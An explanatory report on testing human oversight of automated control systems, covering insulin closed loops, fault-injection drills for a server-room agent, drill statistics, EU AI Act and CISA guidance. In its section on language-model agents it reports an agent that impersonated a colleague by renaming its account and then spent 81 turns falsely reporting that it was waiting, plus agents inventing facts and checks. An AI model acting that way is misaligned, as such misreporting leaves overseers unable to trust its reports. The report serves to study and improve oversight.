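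Blauw and colleagues mainly advise sounding an alarm only when the user has to act. An automated system shouldn't wake someone about a slightly high reading that it can correct by itself. It should warn the user when a sensor fails, insulin has no effect, or low blood glucose requires sugar. They also recommend combining sound, speech, vibration and a visual message, and testing whether users notice and understand each alarm.

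Many parents would like an alarm on their own phones as well. Blauw and colleagues support remote monitoring as an extra, but advise designers not to count it as a safety measure, because the message may arrive late or not at all, and the person who receives it may not respond. The two Cambridge protocols followed this principle by using no remote monitoring. This is sound advice for designing the device, but a family can still benefit from a remote alarm, as long as the pump remains safe when nobody answers it.

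### Faults that the controller hides

Automated delivery can mask a failing part, as the fan controller did. Suppose a loose tube leaks 30 percent of the insulin. The algorithm detects the rise in glucose and increases the dose to 1/0.7, or 1.43 times the usual amount, which brings glucose back to its target. If the dose limit is 1.5 times the usual amount, the system can mask a leak of up to one third. A slightly larger leak would make glucose rise with little warning. Blauw and colleagues recommend catching such leaks earlier with software that compares the insulin delivered with its effect.

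A monitor can also look for mistakes by users. Beneyto, Puig and colleagues (2021), in *A Hybrid Automata Approach for Monitoring the Patient in the Loop*, tested one that runs four models side by side, one each for meals, rest, exercise and sugar eaten to prevent low blood glucose. Each model predicts a range for the next glucose reading. If the reading falls outside the range for what the user is supposedly doing, the monitor looks for a better explanation, such as a meal larger than announced.

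Beneyto and colleagues simulated ten adults who ate 480 meals in total, and overstated or understated the carbohydrate content of 160 of them by 60 percent. The monitor caught 73 of these errors, or 45.6 percent. It did better with omissions, detecting 8 of 10 cases in which the person skipped a recommended snack before exercise. The researchers explain that the insulin controller can counteract a small fault before the monitor detects it.

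Many of the missed meal errors may therefore have been harmless. Even so, someone who misjudges every dinner would benefit from knowing it before the controller fails to compensate. The monitor also helped when a simulated user announced exercise and then didn't do any. The original system kept insulin low for hours, and glucose was in range 38 percent of the time. When the monitor was added, it detected that no exercise had taken place, and time in range rose to 62 percent. Real people behave less predictably than simulated ones, so the monitor still needs to be tested in daily life.

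### Dose limits and the user's need to intervene

A strict dose limit protects against an algorithm that delivers too much insulin, but it can be too low during an illness or a growth spurt, when people need much more insulin than usual. Users then give themselves extra doses by hand. Ware, Wilinska and colleagues (2022) point out in *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* that these manual doses bring back the risk of an overdose.

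Their system offers a compromise called Boost. The user switches it on for a chosen period, and the algorithm gives about 35 percent more insulin than usual while still responding to the sensor. Boost switches off when glucose reaches the target. Someone who normally receives 1 unit an hour would get roughly 0.7 extra units over two hours, in small steps that the algorithm can stop. A manual dose of 3 units goes in all at once and can't be removed.

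Ware and colleagues examined eight weeks of data from 76 users aged 1 to 80, who came from four trials.

| | Days with Boost | Days without |
|---|---|---|
| Time below 3.9 mmol/L | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| Time below 3.0 mmol/L | 0.60% | 0.57% |
| Time in range | 69% | 79% |

Time in range was lower on Boost days, probably because people used Boost when their glucose was already high, so the comparison can't show whether Boost helped. The figures for low glucose are reassuring, but the analysis assigned each low to the calendar day it happened. Insulin from a Boost at 10 pm can still be acting at 3 am, and a low then would count towards the next day, which might be a day without Boost.

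Boost still seems better than making the user choose between a fixed limit and a manual dose. The user adds what the sensor can't measure, such as the start of a fever, and the algorithm continues to set the amount of insulin. But if the sensor reads too high, Boost will add insulin to a dose that is already too large.

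## How can an operator show that oversight will work?

An operator can cause faults on purpose and count how many each alarm, rule or reviewer stops. The insulin trials and accident reports don't show this, because the trials compared whole systems and the reports mostly cover failures.

### What to measure

Suppose the operator of the server room runs 20 drills in which the agent's thermometer sticks at 22 °C while a separate thermometer records the true temperature.

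| Measure | Definition | Example result |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Share of injected faults that a rule or person stops in time to prevent harm | 17 of 20 |
| Detection delay | Time from the start of the fault until someone or something recognises it | Median 6 minutes, slowest 14 |
| False stops | Interventions when nothing is wrong | 4 in a month |
| Quality of intervention | Share of catches that remove the fault and not just its symptom | 12 of 17 |
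| Harm left after recovery | Damage or backlog that remains once the system runs normally again | 3 hours of delayed computing jobs |

In five of the 17 catches, the technician turned up the fans but left the faulty thermometer connected. The servers were safe for the moment, but the agent would slow the fans again as soon as it regained control.

An operator should always report a check's false stops alongside its catch rate, because a check that stops every command also catches every dangerous one. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and eight partner agencies, recommends comparing false alarms with the base rate of real ones. Suppose one in 10,000 of the agent's commands is dangerous, or about one every 35 days, and a check stops 90 percent of dangerous commands and 1 percent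 of harmless ones. Over 10,000 commands, the check makes about 100 false stops and 0.9 correct ones, so a technician who assumes that every stop is false will be right more than 99 percent of the time. The false-stop rate would have to fall to 0.01 percent before about half of the stops were correct.

### Injecting faults

Fault injection means deliberately introducing a fault to see how a system and its overseers respond. The most useful faults for testing a forecasting or control agent are ones that leave its data looking normal.

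| Fault | How to inject it | Sound response | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale data | Send readings from 30 minutes ago with current timestamps | Notice that the temperature doesn't respond to the fans | Correct a gap that has already closed |
| Missing window | Delete an hour of readings | Switch to the fallback and alert a person | Fill the gap with an average and carry on |
| Delayed outcome | Report the effect of each fan change 15 minutes late | Wait, or make smaller changes | Repeat a correction that is already under way |
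| Changed units | Report chilled-water flow in gallons instead of litres | Compare the flow with the pump speed | Request almost four times as much water |
| Failed tool | Make the forecasting tool return last week's forecast | Reject the forecast by its date | Treat it as new |

Each fault should also be tested in an obvious version, such as one with an old timestamp or an error message. The difference in catch rate between the two versions shows how much the oversight depends on faults being obvious. The drill should continue until the data are normal again, because errors can also occur during recovery. For example, a defect in one insulin pump's software could cause a wrong dose when sensor data returned after a gap.

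In a working server room, the operator should inject the fault between the thermometer and the agent, so that the hard rule in the fan unit still receives the true temperature and can end the drill safely. This drill does not test the rule, so the operator should also feed false readings to a spare fan unit.

Staff should know that drills happen but not when. Drills that come too often may measure suspicion rather than everyday attention, which may have happened in the second half of the coding experiment. Some drills should take place at night, when the technician is slowest to respond.

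### Why old data cannot test a closed loop

Replaying recorded data is easier than running drills, but the recorded readings don't change in response to the agent's actions. Suppose a log shows a room at 26 °C, where the old controller raised the fan speed from 40 to 70 percent and the next three readings, taken five minutes apart, were 25.5, 25 and 24.5 °C. The operator replays this log to a new agent, which leaves the fan speed at 40 percent. At that speed, the real room would warm by 1 °C every five minutes and reach 29 °C by the third reading. The replay still shows 24.5 °C, so the agent appears to have kept the room cool without raising the fan speed.

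A replay can't test the overseer's response either. If a technician stops the agent halfway through, the remaining readings don't change, so they can't show whether stopping it was right. A replay can still show whether an alarm recognises a fault and how long that takes, but only up to the first action that differs from the one in the loop record.

A simulator solves this problem by calculating new readings from the agent's actions, but its results depend on how accurately it models the room. CISA recommends testing the AI in stages, first on equipment built for testing, then on realistic systems outside production, including ones with real control hardware, and only then in production. A few drills in the real room can show whether the simulator is accurate enough. If a fan change cools the real room half as much as the simulated one, the simulated catch rates and delays are unreliable.

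### How many drills it takes

A perfect record in a few drills is weak evidence. If oversight misses a share p of faults and the drills are independent, the chance of no misses in n drills is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is a rounded value of −ln(0.05), which is 2.996.

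| Drills without a miss | Upper bound on the miss rate | Time needed at one drill a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10 weeks |
| 30 | 9.5% | 7 months |
| 100 | 3.0% | 2 years |
| 300 | 0.99% | 6 years |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 58 years |

An operator needs about 300 drills without a miss to support a claim that oversight misses fewer than 1 percent of faults. If oversight misses one fault during the drills, the operator needs about 473 drills in total.

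These numbers apply only to the mix of faults in the drills. If the 300 drills contain 60 of each of the five faults in the injection table, the upper bound for any one fault is still about 5 percent. Repeating the same fault with the same technician also provides less evidence than the formula suggests, because the results aren't independent. A new version of the agent may fail in different ways, so drills run on the old version provide less evidence about it.

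A computer can test a hard rule thousands of times overnight, but a technician can't do 3,000 realistic drills. It therefore makes sense to rely on rules to prevent harm that must almost never happen, and to make more modest claims about people. For example, thirty drills without a missed fault would support a claim that a technician misses fewer than one fault in ten.

### One cause that defeats two layers

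Operators often try to reach a low miss rate by combining layers of oversight. If a rule and a technician each miss 10 percent of faults independently, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of faults.

Now suppose a shared cause, such as a thermometer that both rely on, defeats both in 5 percent of cases. Each layer still misses 10 percent overall, so its miss rate m in the other 95 percent of cases must satisfy

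0.05 + 0.95m = 0.10, which gives m = 5.26 percent.

The chance that both miss is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526² = 5.3 percent.

This is more than five times the figure for independent layers. A third layer that relied on the same thermometer would reduce the combined miss rate only to 5.0 percent. Giving the technician a separate thermometer would help much more. If that cut shared failures from 5 percent to 1 percent of cases, and each layer still missed 10 percent overall, the two layers together would miss 1.8 percent.

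An operator who tests the two layers separately will measure a 10 percent miss rate for each, multiply the rates and wrongly conclude that 1 percent of faults get through both. To find the shared cause of misses, the operator has to inject faults into whatever the layers have in common and record which layers noticed each one. This takes many drills, because if 5.3 percent of faults get through both layers, the operator still has a 20 percent chance of seeing none get through in 30 drills.

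### Where errors enter a language-model agent

All the faults in the injection table start in data or tools, but most errors in language-model agents may start elsewhere. Wang and colleagues classified the earliest error that led to failure in each of their 95 runs.

| Kind of error | Runs | A similar drill in the server room |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 40 | Put a plausible but bad plan in the agent's notes |
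| Invented fact, result or check | 25 | Add a false note that someone tested the thermometer today |
| Misread or ignored observation | 10 | Swap two rooms' temperatures in the agent's summary |
| Faulty handoff between agents | 8 | Pass on another room's target temperature |
| Faulty tool or interface | 7 | Make the forecasting tool fail |
| Defective task description | 4 | Leave the temperature limit out of the instructions |
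| Fault in an outside system | 1 | Interrupt the chilled-water supplier's data |

Only eight of the 95 errors began in a tool, an interface or an outside system. Drills that only corrupt data and break tools would therefore miss most of the ways these agents failed, so an operator should also plant false beliefs and bad plans in the agents.

Wang and colleagues open with a case from another collection of runs, in which an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some software. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A rule that stops an agent after a set number of turns without progress would have ended the run much earlier. Such a rule could have applied to 40 percent of the errors in the 95 failed runs.

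A separate judge of the evidence could have caught the most errors, but it was the most direct control in only 11 runs. Requiring a source for every stored fact was the most direct control in 20 runs, mostly because it would have blocked invented facts. The estimate for human review is especially uncertain because no people took part in these runs.

Detection often led to a poor intervention. Agents or their software responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by trying again or changing the plan, but the response removed even part of the error in only four. Typically, the coordinating agent noticed that the team was repeating the same steps and chose a different next step, but kept the false belief that had caused the repetition. An operator who counted only detections in a drill would have recorded such a run as a success.

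Wang and colleagues also found a fault in the software surrounding the agents. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter at the model's provider crashed the coordinating agent. In 25 of those runs, the software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The original dataset lists a different agent as the cause of 21 of these 25 failures. A failed-tool drill should therefore include losing the language model itself, and the operator should check what the remaining software sends to the fans.

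A language model classified the errors, and no person repeated the classification. The model placed the start of the error within one step of an existing human label in 52 of the 88 runs that had one, but the human label marked the decisive mistake, which can come later than the first error. The crash count is more reliable because it came from a simple text search. The estimates of what each control could have reached are more useful for choosing which controls to test than for predicting how well they will work.

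### What current benchmarks leave untested

Benchmarks for time series agents mostly measure the quality of an analysis. *TimeSage-MT* (Kong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models that could run code on 240 tasks, with 2,680 conversational turns in total, using real data from eight fields such as energy and healthcare. All six scored between 35 and 40 out of 100 overall, and each scored 10 to 15 points lower once later steps depended on earlier ones. The models date from early 2026 or before, so current ones may do better.

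Most models wrote code that ran correctly but did much worse on the accuracy of their numbers and facts, so an overseer shouldn't take working code as evidence of a correct answer. The models were also weak at reading basic properties of the data, including missing values and how often readings arrive, which an agent needs to do to notice a missing window. Poor memory caused some of the failures, according to the abstract, but in the detailed results the models were relatively good at remembering earlier findings.

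In forty tasks, the user makes a plausible but misleading suggestion that the agent should object to, which is close to fault injection. Kong and colleagues also tested a fixed workflow with automatic validation. The workflow made a weaker model's numbers more accurate but lowered every score for GPT-5.3-Codex, perhaps because that model already had its own way of planning. Because a check that helps one model can hurt another, an operator has to test an agent together with its checks.

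The benchmark can't measure oversight of a closed loop, because its data are historical and no decision changes a later reading. Its quality checks flag tasks that don't suit scoring on historical data. Another language model grades the decisions because there are no consequences to measure. No human overseer takes part, so the scores don't show how often overseers catch problems, how long detection takes or how much harm remains.

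Chang and colleagues expect future progress to depend on closed-loop testbeds that weigh cost against risk under changing conditions. The beer game and the simulated wheat field are already simple closed loops, but their scores mainly measure the agents rather than their oversight. This gap also exists outside time series. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, reviewed evidence on AI agents up to August 2026 and concluded that agents' ability to act is better documented than anyone's ability to verify their work or recover from their mistakes. Many tests of recovery run in environments that researchers can reset. Zhu and Cai also warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control.

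### The Dagstuhl framework

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for effective human oversight that came out of a 2025 seminar in Dagstuhl, Germany, attended by researchers from fields including computer science, psychology and law. The framework judges oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By this standard, an operator who appoints a supervisor still has to measure that reduction to show that the oversight works.

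The framework separates the task, including the AI system and its users, from the people, tools and organisation that oversee it. Oversight can work on several timescales. A technician who stops a fan command provides real-time oversight. An engineer who sees the forecasts worsen over several weeks and retrains the model provides systemic oversight. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. One person can have several of these roles.

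Gaube and colleagues list five conditions that must hold for people to monitor a system and intervene. Accidents and near misses from trading and power grids show how each condition can fail.

| Condition | Example of failure |
|---|---|
| The information is available | FirstEnergy's alarms stopped working without any sign on the screens |
| People notice it | Knight's staff didn't read 97 emails about the faulty router |
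| They interpret it correctly | A Citigroup trader mistook an error value for the expected size of the sale |
| They are able and willing to act | Citigroup's replacement team saw 284 alerts but didn't escalate them |
| An effective action is feasible | Spain's operators had no time to connect their remaining reactors by hand |

This list is useful after a failed drill because each cause needs a different remedy. For example, more training won't help a technician whose screen never showed the alarm.

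Gaube and colleagues also turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave a decision to the other. This suggests that the template helps people plan. Gaube and colleagues did not test whether using it reduces harm, but drills could provide evidence on that.

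### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults, reject its output and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware that they tend to trust the system too much.

These duties don't apply yet. Under the amended timetable in European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the rules for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, including some safety systems in critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), didn't change the text of Article 14.

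Many control agents will probably fall outside these rules. Under the amendment, AI that has no safety role and is used only for purposes such as efficiency or automation is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A server-room agent that only saves energy would probably not count, but one that cools a hospital's operating theatres might. Being a safety component is only one of the conditions for being high-risk.

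Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require proof that overseers catch errors. It sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't require drills with the people who will do the job. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds that they choose in advance. A provider could include the overseers' catch rate among these measures, but the Act doesn't require this. The EU also sets a five-second deadline for trading alerts, but meeting it doesn't show whether anyone responds to them.

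Technical standards could eventually make the duty more specific. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, which covers quality management.

### Guidance for industrial control

CISA's guidance covers AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical systems such as power grids and water treatment plants. CISA advises operators to limit AI's direct control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also recommends setting thresholds for returning to a system without AI, and planning how to bypass or replace the AI when it fails.

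The advice to keep a human in the loop suits slow processes better than fast ones, such as the final cascade of the Iberian blackout. CISA partly addresses this by suggesting using safety thresholds and alternative sensors to trigger human intervention, but a fast process also needs a rule that acts before a human can respond.

CISA's guidance is voluntary, so it can't require operators to prove that their oversight works. CISA asks operators to learn how often the AI raises false alarms and misses real problems, but its monitoring advice doesn't include measuring how many of the AI's errors their staff catch.
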